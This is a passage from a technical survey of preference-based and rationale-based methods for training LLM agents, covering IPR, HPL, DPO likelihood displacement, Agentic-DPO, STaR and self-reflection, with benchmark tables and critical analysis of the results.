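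To find mistakes, IPR follows an expert run. At each step t, the agent receives the expert's first t − 1 steps, chooses its own action and continues to the end. IPR flags the action as wrong if two conditions hold:

- its step reward is lower than the expert's by more than a threshold;
- the agent's run ends with a lower final reward than the expert's.

In ALFWorld, where a run either succeeds or fails, the threshold was 0.5. If four of five attempts succeed after the expert's action and one of five succeeds after the agent's, the step rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap of 0.6 exceeds the threshold. In WebShop the threshold was 0.01, so almost any difference was enough.

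Xiong and colleagues checked the WebShop labels against a hand-built scoring rule and found up to 82 percent agreement. That check used a threshold of 0.35, so the labels in the training data were probably less accurate.

Unlike the action pairs defined earlier, IPR's "step" pairs contain more than one action on each side. One side is the expert's run from step t to the end, and the other is the agent's. If the agent errs at step 4 and then takes seven more steps, training counts all eight actions as incorrect, even though some of the later ones may have been sensible attempts to recover.

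The shared steps before t would cancel in a whole-trajectory loss, just as the identical searches did, so IPR's step loss is the ordinary trajectory loss applied to runs that branch partway through. IPR improves credit assignment by choosing the branch point so that the loss doesn't penalize any earlier step.

The full loss adds three terms:

L = L_trajectory + L_step + L_imitation

The first applies DPO to whole runs, the second applies it to the branching continuations, and the third is the imitation loss on the expert's run. Xiong and colleagues added the imitation term because DPO controls only the difference between the two sides. It turned out to be the most important of the three. They tested the effect of leaving out each term on WebShop, on new ALFWorld tasks and on InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database:

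| Loss | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without the trajectory term | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without the step term | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without the imitation term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Training on WebShop took 1 hour with imitation alone, 2.5 hours with ETO and 5.3 hours with three rounds of IPR. To reduce this time for new models, Xiong and colleagues trained a separate model on 70,000 scored actions to predict step rewards. Using its predictions in place of the repeated attempts gave a WebShop score of 68.9, between ETO's 67.4 and the full IPR method's 71.3.

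### Groups of actions

Some actions are only useful together. To fetch an apple from a fridge, an agent has to go to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and the first two actions achieve nothing without the third. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an intermediate unit, a group of consecutive actions. Its method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), combines pairs of these groups with ETO's pairs of whole runs and IPR's pairs of continuations.

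HPL first divides each expert run into groups. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- three groups of equal length;
- groups of three actions each;
- a new group wherever the agent is especially unsure of its next action;
- groups that GPT-4o identifies as meaningful subtasks.

For each expert group, the imitation-trained agent writes an alternative group of the same length from the same starting point. The agent then tries to finish the task five times after each group, and the average result is the group's reward. The group loss compares only the two groups, not what comes after them, so it is more local than IPR's step loss.

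Training on the groups follows a curriculum that begins with short groups where the expert's reward is much higher, then adds slightly longer groups and smaller reward gaps, and finally uses all the pairs. The total loss is the sum of the imitation, trajectory, step and group losses.

Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for groups. Comparing short groups ignores later rewards, which introduces bias, but each run supplies several groups, which reduces variance. They prove that suitably long groups keep the bias below any chosen limit ε. The required length is

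k = log( (1 − γ)ε / (2βR) ) / log γ

where R is the maximum reward. In their experiments, β was 0.3 and the highest reward was 1. If we allow a bias of 0.1, the groups need at least 39 actions with γ = 0.9, and 637 with γ = 0.99. ALFWorld runs stopped after 30 turns, and Gao and colleagues themselves describe γ as close to 1 in these environments. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the short groups they used, and the case for those rests on the experiments.

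### Smaller units or more data

Both Xiong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues report averages over WebShop, ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL. Gao and colleagues count success rates as well as rewards on two of these, so the comparisons to make are within rows:

| Experiment | Imitation | ETO | IPR | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 66.4 | 69.4 | – |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 67.3 |
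| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 59.4 |

In the first row, IPR leads ETO by 3 points. But Xiong and colleagues ran up to five rounds of IPR and reported the best result, whereas *Trial and Error* used one or two rounds of ETO. After its first round, IPR scored 63.6 on WebShop, below ETO's 67.4. Xiong and colleagues probably took their ETO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld from *Trial and Error*, since the scores are identical. Their own agents started from fewer WebShop demonstrations and a weaker imitation baseline (60.2, compared with 63.1).

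Removing the step term hurt IPR's performance more than removing the trajectory term did. However, one demonstration can supply a step pair at every point where the agent errs, but only one trajectory pair per round. Removing the step term therefore takes away extra data as well as better-placed labels.

Gao and colleagues reran the comparison more fairly, training ETO and IPR from the same base models and demonstrations with three random seeds for each. IPR's lead shrank to 0.35 points for the larger model and 0.06 for the smaller one, both within the variation between seeds. IPR also required much more computation. For the smaller model on ALFWorld, ETO needed about 30,000 model calls to generate its data, while IPR needed about 750,000 to generate its step pairs.

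This weakens the 2024 case for step pairs but doesn't refute it. Gao and colleagues collected data only once, while IPR's best results came after three or four rounds. The base models also differed. Step labels may help mainly when the agent keeps producing new mistakes to label.

HPL's lead of roughly 4 points is larger than the variation between seeds, but only part of it can be due to the size of the unit. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.8 with the curriculum and 65.3 in a single run without it. HPL also generates a new alternative for every expert group and runs five continuations after each group, which takes about 200,000 model calls beyond those needed for the step and trajectory pairs, although Gao and colleagues say that it reorganizes the same interaction data as the other methods. They found that removing the group loss lowered performance more than removing either of the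 other preference losses, but removing it also removed the extra data.

The comparison of the four ways to form groups is better controlled, because the losses and the curriculum stayed the same. GPT-4o's subtasks gave the highest average for both models, but the best of the simpler rules was only 0.35 points behind for the larger model and 1 point behind for the smaller one. Meaningful boundaries therefore seem to help a little, and most of HPL's gain doesn't depend on them. None of these experiments measured the effect of the unit itself, which would require comparing whole runs, groups and single actions with the number of pairs and continuations held fixed.

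## Why preference training on similar actions can collapse

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the expert action becomes less likely. In the worked update above, the expert action rose from 13.5 to 20.2 percent and the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.621. Suppose the update had moved the log-probabilities to −3.0 and −5.0 instead:

| Action | Reference model | Model after the update | Log ratio |
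|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −2.0 (13.5%) | −3.0 (5.0%) | −1.0 |
| Alternative | −1.5 (22.3%) | −5.0 (0.7%) | −3.5 |

The margin is −1.0 − (−3.5) = 2.5, and with β at 0.1 the loss is about 0.576. The second update is better than the first by this measure, even though the agent now takes the expert action only one time in twenty. The combined probability of the two actions fell from 36 percent to less than 6 percent, and the other 30 points went to actions outside the pair.

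The logarithm makes this outcome easier to reach. The expert action's log-probability can't rise above zero, so in this example it can add at most 2.0 to the margin. The alternative's log-probability can fall without limit, and lowering its probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent adds 2.3. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace DPO's weakness to this imbalance. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over a small set of preference data. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell, and those of the rejected answers fell faster. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the average log-probability of both kinds of answer on test data was lower after DPO.

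### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. The paper considers it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) shows that preference training can shift probability from the preferred answer to harmless alternatives or to answers with the opposite meaning. Both happened when models were trained on a single question with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings of "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that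 gained most. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

For an agent, benign displacement might move probability to the same tool call with its arguments in a different order, while catastrophic displacement might move it to a purchase of the wrong item or a command that the environment can't parse.

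### Why shared tokens make it worse

If every action had its own adjustable score, one DPO update on one pair would always raise the expert action. In a language model, the same weights produce the scores of both actions, so lowering one can drag down the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the condition. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. After one small DPO step,

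change in log π(a⁺ | s) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻ )

where C is a positive number. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product g⁺ · g⁻ is near zero and the expert action rises. If the product is larger than ‖g⁺‖², the expert action falls.

Similar text makes the product large. Suppose the expert's call is `add_to_cart(colour="blue", size="M")` and the alternative is `add_to_cart(colour="red", size="M")`. The loss affects three stretches of text differently:

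- **Before the colour:** the text and its context are identical, so the two gradients cancel.
- **At the colour:** "blue" becomes more likely and "red" less likely, as intended.
- **After the colour:** the loss raises the probability of "M" after "blue" and lowers it after "red". The two contexts are nearly the same, so these pushes act on much the same weights and work against each other.

The downward push is stronger than the upward push on the tokens after the colour if the model is less sure of the size after "red" than after "blue". When we raise or lower a token's log-probability, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If "M" has probability 0.9 after "blue" and 0.8 after "red", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. To the extent that the model uses the same weights in both contexts, "M" becomes less likely in both.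 The whole expert action becomes less likely if the losses after the colour are larger than the gain at the colour.

This account goes back to Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, *Smaug* found that preferred answers lost probability when the two answers in each pair differed by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared endings by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to judge whether a short message was positive or negative. The correct answer became more likely when the answers were one word long, but less likely when both ended in "sentiment". Its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

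Agent actions often resemble these pairs because a plausible mistake is often the right tool with one wrong argument. Closing brackets should have little effect, because the model gives them a probability close to 1 after either the correct or the incorrect argument. Arguments and message text after the first difference probably have a larger effect.

Token overlap doesn't fully explain the collapse. Razin and colleagues saw the preferred answer's probability fall sharply even when the two answers were single words with no tokens in common. Yuan and colleagues prove that the probability of a one-word preferred answer should rise, but their proof holds the model's internal representations of the context fixed, while Razin and colleagues let these change. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a score based on the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers identified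 the pairs that caused the falls much better than token overlap, which was a poor predictor.

Pairs trained together can also interfere with one another. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of semantically similar ones. With many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related answers in others, which the paper proposes as a possible cause of displacement.

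Razin and colleagues addressed this by removing the most similar pairs, which worked better in the refusal experiment than adding an imitation term to the loss. But a similarity filter might remove the red and blue calls above first, even though they differ in exactly the decision the agent has to learn.

### Changing the loss

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the expert action is less likely than it was under the reference model. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the two log ratios, the loss becomes

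L = − log σ( β [ Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ · max(0, −Δ⁺) ] )

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Cho and colleagues object that the model can still lower this loss by suppressing the alternative. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much that can achieve. It replaces the alternative's probability in the loss with a mixture,

π_mix(a⁻ | s) = λ π_θ(a⁻ | s) + (1 − λ) π_ref(a⁻ | s)

When λ is 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half of the alternative's reference probability, so the alternative can add at most log 2 (about 0.69) to the margin. Cho and colleagues prove that, in training on a single pair, the expert action then keeps at least half of its reference probability as long as every step lowers the loss. In the worked example, the expert action's probability couldn't fall below 6.8 percent.

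A simpler repair adds the ordinary imitation loss on the expert action, multiplied by a weight. The table compares the losses on the two worked updates, with λ at 5 for DPO-Positive, λ at 0.5 for Bounded-DPO and a weight of 0.5 on the imitation term:

| Loss | Before training | Expert rises to 20.2% | Expert falls to 5.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.621 | 0.576 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.621 | 0.826 |
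| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.710 |
| DPO with imitation term | 1.693 | 1.421 | 2.076 |

Only plain DPO ranks the harmful update above the useful one. DPO-Positive would rank the harmful update as highly as plain DPO does, at 0.576, if the alternative's log-probability fell by a further 5, which illustrates Cho and colleagues' objection.

They also criticise the imitation term. In their analysis, a small weight didn't fix the problem and a large one pulled the model far from the reference. With the common settings of β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the imitation term pushes on the preferred answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Moving further toward the expert action is less of a concern for agents, because their reference model has usually been trained to imitate the same demonstrations.

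On IFEval, which tests instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO and an imitation term, 72.7 with plain DPO and 72.5 with DPO-Positive. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and tested no agents, so the ranking may not carry over to agents.

### A collapse on WebShop and ALFWorld

Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on single agent actions as a baseline for their own methods. They took the expert actions as preferred and reused the alternatives they had already executed as rejected. On both WebShop and ALFWorld, training collapsed within tens of steps. They report the best checkpoint from before the collapse, using Llama-3.1-8B:

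| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| DPO, best checkpoint before collapse | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Predicting the results of actions | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Written comparisons of actions | 58.2 | 85.2 |

Preference training therefore briefly beat imitation, although choosing the best checkpoint afterwards makes a method look better than it is in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences over these actions are a weaker training target than the observed results or the written comparisons.

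That conclusion may be right for the baseline they ran, but it doesn't follow for preference losses in general. Their discussion of the collapse gives no probabilities for the expert actions, so displacement is only a plausible explanation. The rejected actions may also have contributed. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues drew them at random from the admissible actions, and their examples include checking the inventory and examining a drawer. An imitation-trained agent probably gives most of these a very low probability already. Lowering an action's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million adds 6.9 to the margin but hardly changes what the agent does.

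### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille also contrast expert actions with single alternatives, but surround the preference loss with several safeguards. Their method, Agentic-DPO, works as follows:

1. The model first imitates the expert trajectories. A frozen copy of the result becomes the reference model.
2. At the start of each of five rounds, the current model supplies new hard negatives for the expert states selected for that round. As before, the method keeps the most probable proposal that differs from the expert's decision.
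3. Both actions in a pair share a format, which varies between updates.
4. Each update lowers the preference loss plus 0.5 times the imitation loss on the expert action. Chen and Yuille call this second term the anchor.

Long actions tend to produce larger margins than short ones, because they have more tokens. To offset this, the method replaces β with

β_eff = β / √( length of the longer action in tokens )

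With their β of 0.008, a pair whose longer action has 25 tokens gets 0.0016, and a pair with 100 tokens gets 0.0008.

Chen and Yuille treat the log-probability of a written action as the sum of a score for the decision and a score for its format, so the margin between two actions splits into the same two parts. If the formats are balanced, the gradients from the format part average out to about zero over many updates, leaving the decision as the consistent signal.

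They also alter some histories by inserting a mistake. In their example, the agent has found a customer's ID and should look up an order. The altered history adds a call to `get_product` that returns an error, but the target is still the order lookup. This gives the model some practice at continuing after an error, but the error is artificial and doesn't change the correct next action. A real mistake, such as cancelling the wrong order, would require a different action.

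#### The gradient at the start of training

Chen and Yuille prove that the anchor and the preference loss initially push in the same direction. At one state, let π_ref be the list of the reference model's action probabilities, and let q be the expert's list, which has 1 for the expert action and 0 for the others. If the alternative is a random draw from the reference model, the gradients with respect to the action scores are

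preference loss: (β/2) · (π_ref − q)

imitation loss: π_ref − q

Suppose the reference model gives the expert action a probability of 0.5, a second action 0.4 and a third 0.1. Then π_ref − q is (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and a step against this gradient raises the expert action's score and lowers the other two. If the alternative is always the second action, as might happen under the rule that keeps the most probable alternative, the preference gradient becomes (β/2) · (−1, 1, 0). A step against it raises the expert action's score and lowers only the second action's. Chen and Yuille show that this step also moves the model toward the expert if it is small.

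The result assumes:

- a single state with a finite list of actions, each with its own freely adjustable score;
- a model that is still identical to the reference model;
- for the version with the most probable alternative, an expert that always takes the same action.

It therefore shows that the anchor doesn't oppose the preference loss at the start. It can't show how the anchor prevents displacement, because giving each action a separate score rules out interference from the tokens the actions share. Under these assumptions, plain DPO would also raise the expert action's probability on its first step.

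#### Results

Chen and Yuille tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and averaged each result over three random seeds. They compared their method with ETO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled attempt against others for the same prompt. The results for the smallest and largest models, in percent, were:

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | tau-bench, 2B | tau-bench, 9B | Mind2Web, 2B | Mind2Web, 9B |
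|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 65.2 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 35.2 |
| Imitation | 57.1 | 78.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 45.6 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 83.4 | 92.2 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 42.1 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 92.5 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 48.5 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 88.6 | 32.1 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 94.1 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO also scored highest with the 4-billion-parameter model, but the preference pairs' share of the gain varies by task. On StableToolBench, varied formats alone raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score by 26.3 points, and the rest of the method added 7.5. On tau-bench with the 9-billion-parameter model, varied formats added 2.1 points and the rest added 17.6. Agentic-DPO's lead there over GRPO, the reinforcement learning method compared earlier, is within the variation between seeds, but each GRPO step took more than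 eight times as long. GRPO has no score on Mind2Web because the recordings don't supply the step rewards it needs.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show how much depends on imitation. These are scores on StableToolBench:

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Without varied formats or altered histories | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Without the anchor | 72.5 | 62.5 |
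| Without the imitation warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation with varied formats, no pairs | 83.4 | 72.4 |

Without the warm-up, the models' output became impossible to parse. The untrained Qwen model could already solve 45.2 percent of the tasks, so training apparently destroyed an existing ability. Preference training on these pairs was useful only when the imitation loss anchored it. Without that anchor it was harmful, and both models ended about 10 points below imitation with varied formats.

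The evidence for robustness to new formats is less clear because the reported scores conflict. On altered versions of StableToolBench, the 2-billion-parameter model trained by imitation with varied formats scores 81.1 percent in the main results, but only about 59 to 63 percent on each type of alteration in a separate breakdown. The advantage of Agentic-DPO on these tests is either about 4 points or more than 20, depending on which figure is right.

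Another test supports the claim that the training transfers. A 9-billion-parameter model was trained on ToolACE, a separate collection of tool calls, and then tested on BFCL without further training. On the part of BFCL that uses functions contributed by real users, the model scored 56.1 before the ToolACE training, 51.5 after imitation and 57.2 after Agentic-DPO.

Apart from the inserted errors, Agentic-DPO learns only at states in the demonstrations. Chen and Yuille therefore recommend the method where demonstrations cover the important decisions, and expect tasks that need much exploration to benefit from online training.

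### Why one run collapsed and the other didn't

No published experiment isolates the cause. Chen and Yuille didn't test WebShop or ALFWorld, and the two teams used different models and pairs. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

A missing anchor is the best-supported candidate, since removing the anchor turned a gain into a loss in both of Chen and Yuille's models. The imitation term was also the most important part of IPR's loss. But none of these agents collapsed completely without it, so a missing anchor probably doesn't explain a failure within tens of steps. A missing warm-up did cause a complete failure, but it probably doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' baseline. Their untrained model scored so low on both tests that DPO could hardly have reached 53.1 and 82.8 within tens of steps unless it started from an imitation-trained agent.

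The training settings may matter as much. Training on the step pairs in *Trial and Error* ruined the WebShop agent under ETO's settings, but did little harm with a lower learning rate and a β of 0.5. If the labels were equally noisy in both runs, label noise can't explain the difference, and the size of the updates probably contributed.

Chen and Yuille's β of 0.008 is far below 0.5, and in DPO a smaller β weakens the pull toward the reference model. With β_eff at 0.0016, a pair with a margin of 20 still gets 98 percent of its initial weight, so the loss keeps pushing the two actions apart almost as strongly after the model has separated them. Many optimizers also rescale gradients, so a loss with a small β can still produce large updates when it is the only term. The anchor adds a much larger gradient toward the expert action at most states, which leaves the preference loss as a small correction.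 This would explain why the same β worked with the anchor and did damage without it.

Chen and Yuille's alternatives were mistakes the model was likely to make, updated as the model changed, so lowering their probability could improve the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' random actions on ALFWorld gave the agent less to learn from. But likely mistakes also tend to resemble the expert action, which should increase displacement.

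Training on Zhang and colleagues' pairs with and without an anchor, at several learning rates, would distinguish between these explanations. Recording the expert actions' log-probabilities on held-out states during training would also help. If these fell before the success rate did, displacement would be the likely cause. If they stayed steady while the agent failed, the cause would be something else, perhaps the choice of alternatives.

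## Adding written reasons and corrections to the training text

Other methods keep the imitation loss but change the text that the model imitates. In the shirt example, a sentence about the $20 budget comes before the click on the blue shirt. In other training examples, the agent clicks the wrong item, notices the problem and corrects it. The loss never pushes an action's probability down directly, so these methods avoid the mechanism behind displacement. But they require extra text, which a language model usually writes.

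A rationale is a text that gives reasons for an action and comes before it in the training data. Demonstrations often record only clicks and commands, so the writer of the rationale has to explain an action that someone else has already taken. A rationale is post-hoc if its writer knew the right action before writing it.

### Explaining a known answer

An early version of the technique dealt with questions instead of actions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on datasets that contained questions and correct answers but no reasoning. Each round had four steps:

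1. **Try.** The model read a question, usually after a few worked examples, and wrote a rationale followed by an answer. The team kept the rationale if the answer was right.
2. **Try again with a hint.** If the answer was wrong, the model saw the question again with the correct answer marked. The team kept the new rationale if it ended in that answer.
3. **Remove the hint.** The training example contained the question, the rationale and the answer, as if the model had needed no help.
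4. **Train.** The team trained the original GPT-J on everything collected in that round, and the result started the next round.

One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. When "grocery cart" is marked as correct, the rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries sit before checkout, and that a cart fits best.

The hints are there because the model otherwise learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, and progress stops once it can't solve any new ones. Without hints, Zelikman and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The gradient of the expected reward is

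Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ]

where x is the question, y the correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model samples. Discarding the wrong answers does the work of the term 1(ŷ = y). This argument doesn't extend to hinted rationales, which come from a different prompt. The model might almost never write them without the hint.

STaR reached 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The same model trained to answer directly reached 60.0 percent, and a model 30 times larger reached 73.0 percent. On addition problems, STaR reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained without rationales.

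#### Reasons for randomly chosen actions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to agents in *ReAct Meets ActRe*. They used ReAct, a common format in which the agent writes a thought and then an action. They wanted the agent to explore by taking random actions, but a random action has no thought to go with it.

They therefore prompted a second model, GPT-3.5, to work in the opposite order. This model, called ActRe, takes the history and the sampled action as input and generates an explanation of the action. The team places the explanation before the action, executes the action and continues the run. Unlike STaR's hint, which gives the correct answer, the action given to ActRe may be good or bad. The environment scores the run only at the end, and the team discards any run built this way that fails.

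A run can succeed despite a pointless action in the middle, and the training data will then contain a plausible reason for that action.

Training combines these successes with the agent's own failures, using a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. With K successes and one failure on the same task, the gradient is the sum of two parts:

- (1 − 1/K) times the ordinary imitation gradient on the successes;
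- 1/K times the sum of the contrasts between each success and the failure.

With one success, only the contrastive part remains, which Yang and colleagues expected to make training unstable. With five successes, the imitation part has a coefficient of 0.8, so it acts much like the anchor in Agentic-DPO.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 600 ALFWorld tasks and built 40 new runs for each task the agent had failed. Success on new tasks was 86 percent after the first round, which used only imitation, and 94, 96 and 95 percent after the next three. On WebShop, the agent completed 49 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent for the average human. The paper also reports 100 percent on ALFWorld, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of the four successive agents solved it. The training combined new runs, written reasons and contrast with failures, so the results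 don't show how much the reasons contributed.

#### Adding thoughts to a finished run

In *AGENTBANK*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wrote rationales on a much larger scale, for a collection of more than 51,000 trajectories from 16 tasks. Earlier projects built datasets by having GPT-4 attempt tasks and keeping its successful runs, including its thoughts. One such project discarded over 90 percent of its runs, which left mostly the easier tasks.

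Song and colleagues first collected the correct actions. Some came from official solutions and others from an automated search through simulated homes. For other tasks, they showed GPT-4 its failed run and the correct final answer, asked for a new run, and checked the new actions by executing them.

GPT-3.5-Turbo then received the task and the finished trajectory, with instructions to write a thought for every action, so it could see later steps when explaining earlier ones. The training text contains the task, thoughts, actions and observations, but not the annotation instructions or the correct answer and failed run that GPT-4 had seen.

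To measure the effect of the thoughts, the team trained three models with and without them:

| Model | Familiar tasks, without | Familiar tasks, with | New tasks, without | New tasks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.2 | 41.6 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 45.2 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 36.1 |

Thoughts made little difference on the kinds of task used in training, but added 2.5 to 6.7 points on new ones. Song and colleagues suggest that, without thoughts, the agents copy the style of the training tasks and overfit to them. The gain may also come from thinking before acting, because agents trained on thoughts also write them during the test. For some tasks, GPT wrote the thoughts and actions together, so the results don't isolate the effect of post-hoc rationales.

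Agents scored about the same whether the thoughts in their training text came from GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. On database queries, they scored 58.5 with GPT-4's thoughts and 58.8 with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. On WebShop, they scored 63.4 and 63.2, respectively.

### Reasons based on observed results

The prompts described so far don't show the writer what a competing action would have led to. Asked why the expert clicked the blue shirt, a writer with no view of the red shirt's page has to infer or invent the comparison. A grounded rationale is based on the observed results of the actions. Zhang and colleagues produce such rationales with a method they call self-reflection, which works as follows in the shirt example:

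1. **Sample alternatives.** At the page of results, the model to be trained proposes other actions, such as clicking the red shirt. For ALFWorld, the team asked for up to three.
2. **Execute everything.** The team runs the expert action and each alternative from the same state, and records what the environment returns. One click opens a page for a $15 shirt and the other a page for a $30 shirt.
3. **Ask for a reason.** The same model receives the state, the expert action, the alternatives and all the resulting pages. The prompt identifies the expert action and asks for an internal monologue that compares the options and justifies the expert's choice by its outcome.
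4. **Train.** The alternatives and resulting pages are no longer in the input. From the original state alone, the model learns to write the monologue and then take the expert action.

In the printed example, the reason is that the red shirt suits the customer's colour preference but costs more than $20, while the blue one meets both requirements. Zhang and colleagues hope that a model trained on many such texts will learn to check constraints in general, rather than memorize which shirt was correct.

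The loss is the imitation loss with a longer target. If c is the written reason, a the expert action and s the state, then

L = − Σ log p_θ(c, a | s) = − Σ [ log p_θ(c | s) + log p_θ(a | s, c) ]

The first term trains the model to write the reason, and the second trains it to choose the action after reading that reason. Once the model has read that the red shirt is over budget, it can easily predict the click on the blue one, so most of the judgement has to happen while it is writing the reason.

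The reason also accounts for most of the loss because it is longer than the click. Suppose the reason has 60 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 each, and the click as a whole has a probability of 0.6. The reason then adds about 21.4 to the loss and the click about 0.5. Many of the 60 tokens are ordinary connecting words, so much of the training teaches the model to match the writer's phrasing.

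No term in this loss lowers the probability of clicking the red shirt. The model learns about that action only from the written reason. The team mixes these examples with the original demonstrations so that the model still trains on the expert's format.

#### Results against imitation

Zhang and colleagues compared self-reflection with imitation and with their other method, which first trains the model to predict the results of actions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

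| Environment | Imitation | Predicting results | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCL | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| tau-bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

TravelPlanner tests planning trips that satisfy several constraints, SearchQA tests answering questions with a search engine, and WebArena-Lite uses working copies of several kinds of website. SearchQA scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and scores on the other two are success rates.

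Self-reflection beat imitation in all 24 combinations of three models and eight environments, by 0.6 to 15.0 points. All three models made large gains on TravelPlanner (12.8 to 15.0 points), but on ScienceWorld one model gained 13.3 points while the other two gained 4.6 and 3.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that written comparisons help most with reasoning errors, such as breaking a constraint in a long plan.

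The gains carried over to ALFWorld tasks of the same types set in unfamiliar rooms, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 after imitation, 72.7 after self-reflection, and 78.1 after learning to predict results. With an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop, or half on ALFWorld, self-reflection and predicting results both did better than imitation did with the full set.

The consistency across models and environments is stronger evidence than any single row. The ALFWorld percentages match what a test set of 128 games would give, in which case the gain from 80.5% to 85.2% would be six games. The amount of training may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues say that every method was trained for the same number of steps as imitation, but also that self-reflection used the same number of passes over its data. If the added reasons made the dataset larger, the same number of passes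 would have taken more steps.

### Deliberating over several candidates

In self-reflection, the writer justifies the expert action. SAND, which Xia, Shen and colleagues presented at the conference EMNLP in 2025, trains the agent to consider several candidate actions before choosing one. According to the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), SAND uses self-consistency sampling (drawing several responses from the same model and checking how far they agree) and critiques guided by execution.

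Liu and colleagues implemented SAND as a baseline. At each step of an expert run, the agent proposes five actions, and the experimenters execute them. A model writes a critique of each action based on what happened and combines the critiques into one passage of deliberation. The training target is this passage followed by the expert action.

For the shirt, such a passage might read: "The red one is $10 over budget, the next page of results may have nothing better, and the blue one meets the request." During a real task, the agent has to write a similar comparison when it can't try every option first. Its text is therefore longer than a bare action, and a wrong guess about any option can affect its choice.

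### A mistake followed by its correction

All of these reasons lead to a correct action from a state on a good path, so they don't teach the agent what to do after a mistake. Demonstrations had the same gap, which was one of their main weaknesses. Another kind of training example keeps the mistake in the history and teaches the agent the action that should follow it.

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds such examples by cutting a failed run at the first error the model can detect and joining it to a correct path. Cutting there keeps the incorrect part short. It also trains the model on errors that it has some chance of catching during a real task, because it can already detect them.

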